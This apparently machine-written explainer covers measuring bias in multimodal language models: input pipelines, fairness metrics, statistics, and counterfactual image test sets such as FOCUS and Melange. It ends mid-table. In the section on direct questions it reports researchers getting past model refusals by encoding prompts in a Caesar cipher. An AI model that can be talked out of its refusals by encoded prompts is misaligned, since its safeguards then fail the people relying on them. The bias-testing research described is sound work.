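# Bias in multimodal language models: testing and correcting what images, video and sensor data add

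## How images, video and sensor readings reach a language model, and how they can add bias

A multimodal model is a language model that accepts images, video, sound or sensor readings as well as text. Each kind of input is called a modality. People use these models to describe photographs, answer spoken questions, summarise a day's movement from wristband data or check whether two pictures show the same person. A model shows bias when it treats people differently according to a sensitive attribute (such as gender, race, age or skin tone) and the task does not justify the difference.

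Language models that read only text already have biases. Pictures and sound can add others because they contain demographic cues, such as a face or an accent, which signal a sensitive attribute that nobody has stated. Companies increasingly use models that process both visual input and audio, for example in age checks and healthcare assistants. Elobaid (2026) points out in *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* that they do so without a clear understanding of how the models perform for different groups. Finding the cause of a bias requires knowing how a model turns an input into an answer.

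### One photograph, from file to answer

Gemma 4 is a family of Google DeepMind models that anyone can download. Suppose a user uploads a photograph 1,200 pixels wide and 800 high and asks what the woman in it does for a living. According to *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2026), software first resizes the photograph to fit a limit of 70, 140, 280, 560 or 1,120 tokens, which are the units a language model processes. A text token is a word or part of a word, and an image token is a list of numbers that represents a small area of the image.

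With a limit of 280 tokens, the software shrinks the photograph to 960 by 624 pixels and cuts it into 2,340 squares of 16 by 16 pixels. An encoder, the network that turns an image, sound or signal into numbers, processes all the squares together and produces a list of numbers for each. A pooling step merges each three-by-three block of lists into one, leaving 260 tokens. A projector then converts these into the form the language model uses for words.

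The image tokens then join the tokens of the typed question in a single sequence. The layers of the language model pass information between tokens, and the answer, which the model writes one token at a time, draws on picture and question alike. The whole route fits in one line, here in the notation of *Latent Implicit Visual Reasoning* (2025):

R = M(p(v(I)), l(Q))

I is the image, v the encoder, p the projector, Q the question, l the step that encodes the question, M the language model and R the response.

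Resizing an image can remove detail. A face 100 pixels wide shrinks to 80 pixels at a limit of 280 tokens and to 40 pixels at a limit of 70. Each token covers a square 48 pixels wide, so at the lowest limit a whole face can fall inside a single token. How much this matters depends on the task. When the Gemma Team cut the limit from 1,120 to 280, their largest model's score dropped from 92.0 to 82.8 on questions about infographics but only from 76.9 to 75.8 on MMMU Pro, which tests reasoning about images across many subjects. A tester who does not record the limit cannot repeat the test. The projector needs the same care. *MS-Resampler* (2026) notes that it determines what visual information gets through when developers leave the encoder and the language model unchanged.

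Other developers vary this design. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a projector that merges two-by-two blocks, plus a separate path that adds outputs from three levels of the encoder directly to the first three layers of the language model. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 has no separate encoder and uses a single matrix multiplication to turn raw image squares 48 pixels wide into tokens.

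Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, found that this last design mostly moves the encoding stage, where bias can arise, into the model's early layers. They gave Gemma 4 12B the same images with different captions, and the same speech with different pictures and prompts, and compared the model's internal numbers layer by layer. Through the first 12 of its 48 layers, the accompanying input made almost no difference. A search for the origin of a bias therefore has to include these early layers.

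### Video, speech and sensor signals

Video reaches the model as a series of still frames. The standard software for Qwen2.5-Omni, a 2025 model, takes two frames a second, up to a maximum of 768 per video, according to *Out of Sight, Still in Mind* (2026). A 41-minute film is therefore reduced to about one frame every three seconds, and a glance or gesture between two frames never reaches the model. The same software cuts off the sound after five minutes. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a newer model that uses a variable frame rate, turns every 160 milliseconds of sound into one token, and interleaves pictures and sound with written timestamps so that it can match them.

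Speech can reach a language model in two ways. In a cascade, a speech recogniser writes a transcript and the model receives only the words. In direct processing, an audio encoder converts the sound itself, so the model also receives information about accent, pitch and emotion, as Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues explain in *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026).

Sensor signals are the least standardised. *PocketTSLM* (2026) includes a survey of the options. The simplest is to write out the readings, or statistics computed from them, as text, though statistics alone lose the shape of the signal. Another is to encode the signal and place the result among the word tokens as a "soft prompt". *MotionTeller* (Zhang, Pillai and colleagues, 2025) does something close to this. An encoder processes minute-by-minute movement data from a wearable device, a small projector maps the result into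 the language model's space, and the unchanged language model writes a summary of the person's day. A third option keeps the signal separate and links it to the language model through extra connections called cross-attention. *OpenTSLM* (2025) covers a soft-prompt version and a cross-attention version for medical signals.

### Early and late fusion

Fusion means combining several modalities into one representation or one decision. Researchers use "early" and "late" fusion in more than one sense, so readers who compare papers need to check which meaning each paper uses.

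The terms "early fusion" and "late fusion" often describe a model's architecture. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines late fusion as attaching separate encoders and projectors to a finished language model, as in LLaVA, and early fusion as mapping all modalities into one shared space from the outset, as in Chameleon. It places Qwen3-VL in between, as "mid-fusion", because the model keeps its encoder but joins it more deeply to the rest of the network. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (Liew, Suzuki and Tokui, 2026) uses the same terms to describe when images enter training. Early fusion mixes them in from the first step, and late fusion adds them after the model has learned from text. In work on medical data and sensors, late fusion often means that separate models make their own predictions and a final step combines them.

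Neither choice has been clearly shown to increase or reduce bias. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that early-fusion architectures did better than late-fusion ones at small sizes and about as well at larger sizes. Liew and colleagues, using models of up to 3.5 billion parameters, found that adding images late favours vision but somewhat weakens skill with text, and that the advantage for vision shrinks as models grow. Both studies compared how well models predict their data, which is weak evidence of how they treat different groups.

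### Four ways an added input can create bias

An image or recording can reveal who a person is when the text does not. For example, a spoken question about a rent dispute reveals the speaker's accent, which a typed question would not. Giving the model a transcript instead of the audio, or cropping a face out of an image, removes most of the cue but also removes information that the task may need.

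The input can also be less accurate for some groups before the model starts reasoning. According to Elobaid's review of earlier work, speech recognisers make more errors with minority dialects and non-native speakers, so a language model may receive garbled versions of these callers' questions. The model could treat every transcript the same way and still serve these callers worse, and instructing it to be fair will not restore the missing words.

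The encoder also brings associations from its own training data. If most of the nurses in its training photographs were women, it may represent a man in scrubs as something other than a nurse. Developers commonly train the encoder before they attach it, and the Gemma Team kept theirs frozen while training the language model, so its associations did not change. The Qwen Team trained only the projector of Qwen3-VL at first and then all parts together, so later data could reduce or increase the encoder's bias. The design alone makes this source of bias plausible, but experiments on the training data are needed to show how much it contributes in a given model.

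Finally, fusion can drop or outweigh part of the evidence. For example, if a patient grimaces while saying "I'm fine", the model may go by the words. In *Words Speak Louder?*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) collected 620 clips in which the words suggest the wrong sentiment, for instance through sarcasm. They tested three vision-language models from 2024 and 2025 on the clips, once as muted video and once with the transcript added. Adding the transcript lowered accuracy by 46.1 to 53.1 percentage points, so the models could often read the faces but lost that benefit once they had the words. The drop is this large partly because Wang and colleagues kept only clips whose transcripts had already misled most of a panel of four text-only models, so the result applies to hard cases rather than ordinary conversation.

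Models do not always favour text when it conflicts with an image. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) gave 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, one passage as text and a conflicting passage as a picture of text. On one of the two datasets, 8 of the 13 models switched their overall preference between text and picture when the order of the passages changed. Audio language models, however, strongly favoured text over conflicting speech in the tests of *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026), which covered both orders. A tester therefore has to measure this preference for the specific model and prompt layout being used.

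When a model gives one kind of input more weight than another, it becomes biased between groups whose evidence appears in different kinds of input. For example, a model that judges pain mainly by people's words will miss more of the pain of those who say little about it.

### Measuring the difference

Association bias is a tendency to link a group with a job, trait or status when nothing in the input supports the link. For example, a model might call a man in scrubs a doctor and a woman in the same scrubs a nurse. A performance gap means that the system is right more often for some groups than for others.

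Association bias can leave traces inside a model. In *Beyond Attribute-Centric Fairness*, Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) reasoned that changing "male CEO" to "female CEO" should shift a model's internal numbers in the same direction and by the same amount as changing "male nurse" to "female nurse", if the model represented gender the same way for both jobs. In Janus, a model that handles text and images, such shifts pointed about 30 degrees away from their average direction. Lin and colleagues attribute the deviation to stereotypes, but some of it may come from real differences in what the job words mean, so they also try to filter that part out.

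For yes-or-no decisions, three simple measures cover most needs. Take a model that reads a photograph and a short description and flags patients as urgent. P stands for the share of cases, and the upright bar means "among":

- Gap in outcome rates: P(flagged | group A) − P(flagged | group B)
- Gap in false-positive rates: P(flagged | not urgent, group A) − P(flagged | not urgent, group B)
- Gap in false-negative rates: P(not flagged | urgent, group A) − P(not flagged | urgent, group B)

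When the gap in outcome rates is zero, the model satisfies demographic parity. Suppose each group has 100 patients, of whom 50 are urgent.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 of 100 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 0 points |
| Not urgent, but flagged | 5 of 50 (10%) | 15 of 50 (30%) | −20 points |
| Urgent, but missed | 5 of 50 (10%) | 15 of 50 (30%) | −20 points |

The model satisfies demographic parity but still misses three times as many urgent patients in group B as in group A. Conversely, if 50 patients in group A and only 30 in group B were urgent, a model that made no errors would show a 20-point gap in outcome rates and no gap in error rates. Error rates are more informative when a question has a right answer, while outcome rates suit questions without one, such as which of two strangers looks more trustworthy.

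Averages can hide large differences between groups. Elobaid asked four models released in 2025 whether two photographs showed the same person. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 80.1 percent of the time for Asian women and 94.5 percent for both Black women and White men. Averaged over race, women trailed men by only 3 points, because Asian women trailed Asian men by 11 points while Black women led Black men by 7. Accuracy also combines two kinds of error that harm different people. Failing to match a person with their own photograph locks that person out, and matching two different people lets an impostor in.

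### How certain a measured difference is

A test uses a sample of images or recordings, and another sample would give somewhat different numbers. A confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed a 95 percent interval each time, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true value. For a success rate p measured on n independent cases, an approximate interval is

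p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Elobaid used 120 samples per group for image tasks, which gives an interval of about 73 to 87 percent for Asian women and about 90 to 99 percent for White men. The interval for the difference is roughly 6 to 23 points, which excludes zero. Video tasks had only 20 samples per group. With so few, a score of 80 percent has an interval of about 62 to 98 percent, so a difference of one or two clips between groups is not meaningful. The formula for these intervals also assumes independent cases, but the face collection that Elobaid drew on has 20,000 photographs of only 800 people, and several pictures of one person provide less information than the same number of pictures of different people.

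A significance test calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups did not differ. This probability is the p-value, and researchers customarily call a result significant when it is below 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that the model is fair, and a high p-value does not prove equal treatment, because a small or insensitive test can miss a real difference. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues had an AI judge score 2,880 answers to spoken questions for helpfulness and found no significant effect of accent (p = 0.33). When the judge compared answers in pairs, answers to Eastern European-accented speech won 142 comparisons and lost 192 (p = 0.007).

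The strength of the evidence from that p-value of 0.007 depends on how many tests the researchers could have run. Six accents make 15 pairs. If accent made no difference and someone tested every pair at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 54 percent, treating the tests as independent. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues mention no correction. Testing each accent's overall record would mean six tests and a threshold of 0.0083, and their result is just below that. But they also had the judge compare the answers on respectfulness and assumed competence. Including those comparisons makes 18 tests and lowers the threshold to 0.0028, so the result is no longer significant. Testers should decide which tests to count together before they see the results. In Elobaid's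 data, the gap between Asian women and White men remains significant after correcting for all 28 pairs among the eight groups.

### What demographic labels leave out

All of these measures require someone to sort people into groups. Elobaid's gender task and the gender attribute that Lin and colleagues studied each had only two categories, which leave out people who are neither. An annotator who labels people by appearance can also get their gender wrong. Perceived gender may still be the right variable for studying how a model reacts to a face or voice, and Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues accordingly write of "male-presenting" and "female-presenting" voices. How people describe themselves matters more when the question is whom the system harms.

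Race labels have the same problem, and their categories also vary by country and dataset. The face collection in Elobaid's test labels people as Asian, Black, Indian or White. Its "Asian" category excludes Indians, and it has no category for people of mixed ancestry. A result for "Asian women" in one dataset may not apply to women given the same label in another.

Skin-tone scales avoid some of this by recording what a camera can see. The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised the six-type Fitzpatrick scale in the 1970s to predict how skin reacts to ultraviolet light, and it draws finer distinctions among light skins than among dark ones. It is also hard to apply. Elobaid counted an answer as right if it fell within one type of the label, reasoning that even trained dermatologists agree only moderately. Under that rule, with equal numbers of each type, a model that always answered "type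 III" would score 50 percent. Three of the four models scored between 43 and 54 percent, so their results are no evidence that they could judge skin tone.

The Monk scale, which the sociologist Ellis Monk developed and Google released in 2022, has ten tones and covers dark skin in more detail. Raters still have to match a photograph to a swatch, and brighter light or a different camera can change the same person's rating by a tone or more. Neither scale records ancestry or facial features, so a model can treat two people with the same skin-tone score differently because of the race it infers for each.

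## Building test images that differ only in the person shown

Suppose a tester shows a model 500 photographs of women and 500 of men and asks whether each person could become a nurse. If the model answers yes more often for the women, the cause may be a gender stereotype. But the photographs may also show women more often indoors, beside children or in brighter clothes, and the model may be reacting to those details. Researchers call a feature a confound if it varies with the group and may cause the measured difference. To rule out confounds, a tester needs counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of inputs made to differ only in a sensitive attribute such as gender.

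### How ordinary photographs mislead

Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, looked for confounds in four collections of real photographs used to test for gender bias: COCO-gender, FACET, MIAP and PHASE. They picked equal numbers of women and men and reduced each picture to one feature at a time. They shrank the picture to 8 by 8 pixels to isolate colour, blacked out the person to isolate the background, and kept only a list of the objects a detector found to isolate objects. They then trained a classifier to guess the person's gender from what was left, where random guessing would be right half the time.

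The classifier was correct 71 to 81 percent of the time when given only the list of objects, depending on the collection. It was correct 58 to 66 percent of the time with only the background and 56 to 68 percent with only colour, while lighting gave results close to chance in three of the four collections. Clothing may explain part of the result for objects, because the detector's list can include items such as a skirt, which many people would count as part of gender presentation rather than as a confound.

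Hirota and colleagues then altered one feature at a time to see whether the measured bias moved. They shifted the hue, changed the brightness, blurred the background, or blacked out 10, 20 or 30 percent of the objects. Human viewers confirmed that none of this affected which gender they saw. Six open models answered questions such as "Is this person selfish?" with yes, no or unsure. The bias score was the share of men for whom the model said yes minus the share of women, and the shift was

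Δ = 100 × |(original score − altered score) / original score|

Blacking out a tenth of the objects changed the bias score of LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a 2024 model, by about 20 percent on average. Slightly blurring the background changed it by 166 percent on COCO-gender but only 8 percent on FACET. Adjusting brightness almost always changed scores by less than 10 percent, as expected for a feature with little connection to gender. The alterations also changed how the models ranked. On FACET, Qwen2-VL-7B went from least biased to second most biased when objects were hidden.

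The largest percentages look more dramatic than they are because Δ divides by the original score, so a gap that grows from 1 percentage point to 2.7 counts as a shift of 170 percent. Some shifts are also erratic. Blacking out 10, 20 and 30 percent of the objects moved Qwen2-VL-7B's score on FACET by 41, 2 and 69 percent. If objects had a steady influence, removing more of them would move the score further each time, so some of this movement is probably noise. The results still show that a gender gap measured on ordinary photographs can depend heavily on things other than gender.

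Hirota and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a test set without confounds. Nobody can label every feature of a photograph, removing everything that correlates with gender also removes useful information, and image generators add their own biases. They recommend publishing Δ next to every bias score. In their example, a model with a gap of 0.05 and an average Δ of 10 percent is "more reliably unbiased" than one with a gap of 0.03 and a Δ of 50 percent. The example is not convincing, because a 50 percent increase would raise the second model's gap only to 0.045, still below the first model's 0.05. Δ measures how unstable a score is, but not what the score would be without the confounds. Estimating that score requires better images, and testers have tried several kinds.

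### Photographs of real people

A common starting point is a large collection of labelled faces. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) built one, *FairFace*, from Flickr photos, aiming for balance among seven race groups. According to the survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), crowd workers labelled race, gender and age, and the developers rechecked faces where the workers and a trained model disagreed. Kärkkäinen and Joo found that a classifier trained on these faces was more accurate on new photographs than classifiers trained on older, mostly White collections, and about equally accurate for each race and gender.

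FairFace has photographs of many real people, sorted into fairly detailed categories. *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025), an audit of stereotypes about healthcare jobs, used it because it is balanced, separates East Asian from Southeast Asian faces, and includes Middle Eastern ones. But no two of its photographs differ only in the person shown. Using thousands of faces averages out accidental differences in lighting or expression, but not systematic ones, such as more makeup on women.

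FairFace is also not fully balanced. When *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024) merged its nine age bands into five, the group sizes were uneven across both race and age. *DISCO* (2025) rejects FairFace's race category as unstable and without scientific basis, but used the label "Black" to stand for darker skin because its experiments needed skin tone, which FairFace does not record.

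Close-ups of single faces cannot show how a model compares people in a scene. For *BBQ-V*, first released as SB-Bench, Narnaware, Vayani and colleagues (2025) collected web photographs of several people together. They started from BBQ, a text test built on short stories that do not reveal which of two people did something. They replaced descriptions such as "a young college student" with "individuals in the image" and searched for photographs to match. They kept only photographs that three AI models all judged relevant, removed cartoons and generated pictures, and blurred faces for privacy. A typical test item pairs a photograph of two people leaving an office with the question of who works as a secretary.

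Of the 19 models tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the highest fairness score, 80.9 out of 100, and Llama 3.2 Vision 11B had the lowest, 43.4. Models had the most trouble with physical appearance, age and disability. Four models also answered the questions without the photographs and scored 15 to 19 points higher. Some of that difference is unsurprising, since a model has little reason to pick anyone when it isn't shown a photograph.

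These scenes resemble the photographs people upload, but two people in a real photograph differ in clothing, posture and position all at once. Blurring the faces makes a model rely more on such cues. In one failure, a model inferred from a man's traditional dress that he controlled his wife. BBQ-V can therefore show that a model stereotypes people, but not which cue is responsible. Testers have also reused it for requests to point at people, but that use belongs with safety testing.

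The problem is worse with news photographs. In *Bias in the Picture*, Narayanan, Khazaie and Raza (2025) paired pictures from mainstream outlets with open questions. A language model drafted the labels, and people checked them. An AI judge then scored the answers of 15 models for bias from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more bias. Scores were generally highest for gender and occupation. InternVL2.5, for example, scored 29.8 on occupation but 5.1 on race.

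The news pictures are varied and realistic, and cover situations a tester might not think to invent. But news coverage reflects who holds power, so job, clothing and setting are likely to vary with gender and race. A model may also recognise a famous face and base its answer on training data about that person. Narayanan and colleagues did not match pictures across groups or run significance tests. Their scores measure how biased the answers sound, not whether the answers differ for women and men in comparable pictures.

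### Generated images

An image generator lets the tester specify the person and the scene. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *VLBiasBench*, wrote image descriptions for Stable Diffusion XL and inserted "African", "European", "Asian" or "Hispanic" to get a version for each group. When a question's text was meant to supply the evidence, they asked for plain half-length portraits to avoid accidental details, such as a nurse's uniform on a woman. They also point out that new images, unlike public photographs, cannot already be in a model's training data.

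The main results came from 17 models. GPT-4o gave the most correct answers in most categories. Gemini Pro Vision answered 73 percent of questions about race and 74 percent of those about socio-economic status correctly, but only 61 percent of those that combined the two. A tester who examined each attribute separately would have missed that drop. The images are still not true pairs, because changing one word in a description usually makes the generator draw a new person in a new pose.

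For *VIGNETTE*, Raj, Wei and colleagues (2025) generated pictures of people doing 75 activities, from cooking to programming, and placed two people side by side. They tested three small open models, whose assessments of a person depended partly on who else was in the picture. For example, the models more often described an Indian or Vietnamese person as struggling with a task when the other person was Western, but they did not more often describe a Western person as struggling when the other person was Indian or Vietnamese.

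The size of VIGNETTE is misleading because its more than 30 million paired images come from about 12,000 pictures per gender, roughly one for each combination of identity and activity. An odd picture therefore appears in many pairs, and people checked only a 10 percent sample. The set also includes nationalities such as German and Greek. Nationality is not visible, so the generator can signal it only through looks, dress or surroundings, which may be stereotypes.

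In *Melange*, Rezaei, Asgary and Jalili Sabet (2026) left out nationality and sexual orientation for this reason. They generated up to 50 pictures of each character, used a model to tag every picture for age, gender and race, and then combined two characters and a background into one scene. The two characters had to match on every tag except the one under test. In a scene about wealth, for instance, both might be adult Asian women. Human annotators checked the results.

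Rezaei and colleagues gave 23 open models, some of them from 2026, the same unanswerable questions as text and as pictures. Every model chose "unknown" less often when given a picture, by 29 percentage points on average. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the best model on text, dropped from 96 to 54 percent. An inability to read the pictures does not explain the drop, because in a separate check of seven models, all could tell which person had the attribute in question more than 90 percent of the time. When models chose a person, the choice matched a common stereotype about three quarters of the time.

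The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the answer options also changed, from descriptions of the two people to "left" and "right". The matching is also coarse. A tag such as "adult" covers several decades, and Rezaei and colleagues did not control facial expression or clothing colour. If the generator draws poorer people frowning, a model may react to the frown rather than to the person's apparent poverty.

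Results from generated images may not carry over to real ones. Narnaware and colleagues recreated part of BBQ-V with generated images and found that scores differed from those on the real photographs by 19.9 percent for Gemma-3-12B and 13.6 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore used a generator to change only the face in real photographs. They present the resulting test set, FOCUS, in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*.

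| Set | Built by | Images | Size | Groups covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | Kärkkäinen and Joo | Real faces | 108,501 images | 7 race groups, 2 genders, 9 age bands |
| BBQ-V | Narnaware and colleagues | Real scenes with several people | 4,497 images, 14,144 questions | 9 categories, including age, disability, religion and nationality |
| Bias in the Picture | Narayanan and colleagues | News photographs | 1,343 image-question pairs | Age, gender, race, occupation, sport |
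| VLBiasBench | Wang and colleagues | Generated | 46,848 images, 128,342 questions | 9 categories, plus race combined with gender and with socio-economic status |
| VIGNETTE | Raj and colleagues | Generated, two people side by side | Over 30 million paired images | 8 categories, more than 150 identities |
| Melange | Rezaei and colleagues | Generated, two matched people in a scene | 126,400 images, 12,640 scenarios | 7 categories, including age, race, religion and disability |
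| FOCUS | Chen and colleagues | Real photographs with edited faces | 480 images from 48 photographs | 5 race groups, each with 2 genders |

None of these studies tested a commercial model newer than 2025, so they provide no direct evidence about GPT-6 or Gemini 4.

### Editing only the face

Chen and colleagues built and checked their set as follows.

1. They chose eight photographs for each of six jobs (CEO, doctor, cook, nurse, teacher and lawyer), each with a clearly visible face and a realistic workplace.
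2. They wrote one instruction for the image editor Nano Banana Pro and changed only the name of the target group in it. The instruction fixes the background, camera angle, posture, clothing, expression, apparent age and lighting. It allows changes to skin and facial features, lets hair or accessories change only if the new face would otherwise look wrong, and forbids caricature.
3. They produced ten versions of every photograph, one for each combination of race and gender, and left the originals out of the test. Every image that a model saw had therefore gone through the editor, which prevents a comparison between untouched and edited faces.
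4. They measured where the pixels had changed. The average difference was 0.141 inside the face area and 0.022 outside it, so the edits were mostly but not entirely confined to the face.
5. They asked GPT-4o to name the race and gender of the person in a subset of the images. It agreed with the intended race 97.9 percent of the time and with the intended gender every time.
6. They had a model label each expression as smiling, neutral or serious. In 12.1 percent of images the expression differed from the most common one among versions of the same photograph. Removing those images hardly changed which groups the models felt safest approaching.
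7. They looked for mismatches between face and body, since a woman's face on a man's body might confuse a model. The gender gap in salary answers was 0.129 on all images and 0.112 on those where the new face matched the gender of the original person, so mismatches explain little of it.

AI models did much of this checking, and they could miss the same problems as the models being tested. A tester who repeats the procedure should also have people, ideally including members of the groups shown, check a sample of the images.

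In the most revealing check, Chen and colleagues edited 12 of the photographs again with a different editor, OpenAI's GPT-5 Image, and compared the direction of each gap, job by job. In GPT-5's salary answers, the gender gap had the same direction with both editors for every job. In the salary answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-Plus, the direction matched for only half the jobs, as would be expected by chance. With two photographs per job, such disagreement may be noise, but it means that the direction of a small gap in a single job is not reliable evidence about the model.

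The clearest results came from showing models two versions of a photograph together and asking which person looked likely to earn more. The models mostly chose men over women, often favoured White men, and rarely chose Black women. When asked whom they would feel more comfortable approaching for directions, they tended to choose women. But the prompt told the models to approximate how people in society might judge others, "even if these judgments may reflect stereotypes". The answers therefore show that the models can reproduce the stereotypes, but are weaker evidence that they would apply them unprompted.

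The models' answers differed less between groups when the models were asked about one image at a time, without such an instruction. Chen and colleagues estimated how much their results depended on the particular photographs. The average gender gap was distinguishable from zero in only one of eight combinations of model and question, and the average race gap in four.

The researchers also compared Gemini's answers on FOCUS with its answers on VisBias, an earlier set of real photographs in which the surroundings vary. They measured how far each group's answers departed from the overall pattern. For salary, the figure fell from 19.4 on VisBias to 3.9 on FOCUS for Black people, and from 25.8 to 2.1 for Middle Eastern people. For education, the figure for Black people rose from 2.5 to 4.9. The two sets contain different photographs, so the surroundings may not explain the whole change. Still,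 the figures suggest that confounds can hide a bias as well as exaggerate one.

### One pair and one question

For example, an editor could make two versions of a photograph of a teacher in a classroom, one showing a White man and the other a Black man. The tester shows each version to the model in a separate conversation, so that one answer cannot influence the other, and asks the same question both times. Chen and colleagues ask, "What is this person's annual salary?" and offer six options from under $20,000 to over $100,000. The model might choose $60,000 to $80,000 for the White version and $40,000 to $60,000 for the Black version.

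The classroom, clothes and posture cannot explain the difference, because both pictures share them. But the model's answers may be unstable. When Chen and colleagues flipped images left to right, which changes nothing about the person, about 18 percent of the salary answers changed. The edit may also have made one man look older or less cheerful. A useful control is to run the editor twice for the same group. If the model's answers differ as often between two White versions as between a White and a Black version, the difference within the pair is not evidence of racial bias.

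One pair therefore proves very little, so the tester has to repeat the comparison with many photographs. Suppose the model gives different answers for 14 of 48 pairs. If the White version gets the higher salary in seven and the Black version in the other seven, the model is inconsistent but favours neither group. If the White version gets the higher salary in 12 of the 14, chance is an unlikely explanation, because 14 flips of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven only about 1.3 percent of the time (p = 0.013).

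Even then, we can't tell from the result whether skin tone or facial features mattered, because the editor changed both together. We also can't use it to predict what happens when the model has better evidence. Chen and colleagues also gave models a short biography along with the picture and asked for a salary recommendation. GPT-5's recommendations then showed no clear overall effect of race (p = 0.055) or gender (p = 0.35), although effects in opposite directions in different jobs can cancel out in such a test. Llama 3.2 90B's recommendations still showed a clear effect of race.

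Identical answers do not prove equal treatment. If two versions of a photograph show a surgeon, a model asked to estimate the person's income might choose "over $100,000" for both, which could hide a difference of $50,000. A tester should choose answer options that leave room for a difference to appear. The tester should also change one attribute at a time, because comparing a White man with a Black woman cannot separate the effect of race from that of gender.

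### Signs of a faulty set

Several of these faults are invisible in any single image and appear only when the tester compares whole groups.

- A classifier can guess the group with the face covered. On a set in which only the face was edited, it should do no better than chance. The background test of Hirota and colleagues was similar but blacked out the whole person.
- Hands or limbs look damaged or merged, or many faces look alike. Wang and colleagues found such faults in generated images and had to remove them by hand, because automatic filters rarely catch them.
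- Expression or apparent age changes more for one group than for others. An overall rate can conceal this. The 12.1 percent of changed expressions in FOCUS amounts to about 58 images, and each group has only 48.
- Viewers disagree with the labels, or recognise a group only by its props. Models identified the intended religion in 85 percent of Melange scenes, although religion is not visible in a face, so the generator must have added clues such as headwear.
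- Quality filters remove more images of one group than of another. The remaining images may then be the most stereotyped ones, because those are the easiest for a filter to recognise.
- The number of images is far larger than the number of source photographs. Ten versions of one photograph are not ten independent cases.
- The result disappears or reverses when the tester removes one source photograph or uses a different editor.

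## Choosing the questions and scoring the answers

Even with well-made images, the result of a bias test depends on what the tester asks. A model may decline to say which of two people looks like a secretary, describe both in neutral words, and still write more stories about nurses for users who look like women. Testers have tried direct questions about one person, comparisons of two people, high-stakes decisions, open-ended descriptions, and tasks unrelated to the person. Some studies count an answer such as "I can't tell" as correct, and others discard it.

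### Direct questions about one person

The simplest test shows the model one photograph and asks about the person in it. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) uses questions about personality (such as whether the person is honest), skills and jobs. The options are "yes", "no" and "unsure". Their order varies, which matters because models can favour an answer because of its position in the list.

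*VisBias* (Huang, Qin et al., 2025) calls such questions explicit because they ask the model to judge someone openly. Implicit questions set a different task, such as describing a picture, in which the model may reveal a judgement. For the explicit questions, Huang and colleagues collected 700 photographs of people in seven jobs and asked about each person's income, education, politics and religion. The answer options did not include "cannot tell". GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused at least 98.8 percent of the time, and the researchers classed refusals as unbiased.

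They then tried to get around the refusals by writing the questions in a Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one three places later in the alphabet. GPT-4o still refused, but GPT-4V and Gemini answered. Gemini assigned higher incomes to men than to women, and both models assigned men more education. These answers reveal associations that refusals normally hide, but they are weaker evidence of harm, because an ordinary user would have received a refusal and a model with no "cannot tell" option has to guess.

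### Comparisons of two people

Asking a model to compare two people can expose a preference that separate questions don't reveal, because a model that calls everyone well educated may still rank one person above another. Huang and colleagues chose 70 pairs of people with the same job and asked whether the first person earned more, or was more educated, than the second. They swapped the pictures and reworded the question to ask whether that same person earned less or was less educated. A model that consistently ranks one person higher has to give different answers to the two versions, while a model that always answers "yes" or always answers "no" gives matching answers and counts as unbiased.

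On income, GPT-4o gave different answers for none of the pairs and Gemini 1.5 Pro for 7.1 percent, rising to 30.0 percent in cipher. On education, LLaVA-v1.6, an open model, gave different answers for 21.4 percent. The counts are small, since 7.1 percent of 70 pairs is five. The measure also ignores direction, so a model that ranked men higher half the time and women higher the other half would score the same as one that always ranked men higher.

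Testers can also miss a stereotype if they ignore whether each question is favourable or unfavourable. In Melange, the set of generated two-person scenes, half the questions are unfavourable, such as "Who is out of touch with modern times?", and half are favourable, such as "Who is up to date with modern times?" A model that stereotypes older people picks the older person for the first and the younger person for the second, so the choices cancel out if testers only count how often it picks the older person. Counting this way, Rezaei and colleagues found that 49.6 percent of the models' choices matched a stereotype, which looks like chance. When they took the wording into account, the figure was 77.0 percent.

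Models also chose the neutral option, "unknown", more often when it came last (66.7 percent of the time) than when it came first (60.9 percent). Melange puts it in each position about equally often, so the effect largely cancels out, but a test with a fixed order would have to correct for it.

### Hiring, legal and medical decisions

Questions about consequential decisions are closer to the uses that worry people most. In *FairLens*, Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026) showed eight models 1,505 photographs of adult faces and asked 69 questions about each, 38 of them multiple-choice. Some questions include the evidence needed to answer them. In one, a candidate has the experience and qualifications for a job and the model must decide whether to offer an interview, so the right answer is "yes" whoever is in the picture. Other questions depend on something a face cannot show, such as whether the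 person is a nurse or a doctor, is in pain, or poses a security threat, so the right answer is "cannot tell".

Khazaie and colleagues call the share of right answers "soundness". Their test benefits from mixing questions that supply the evidence with questions that don't, because a model that always answered "cannot tell" would do badly on the first kind. The researchers also measured how often a model assigned a role or status that the picture could not support, and how much that rate differed between groups.

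| Model | Sound answers | Unsupported role or status | Largest difference between groups | Free-text answers flagged as biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
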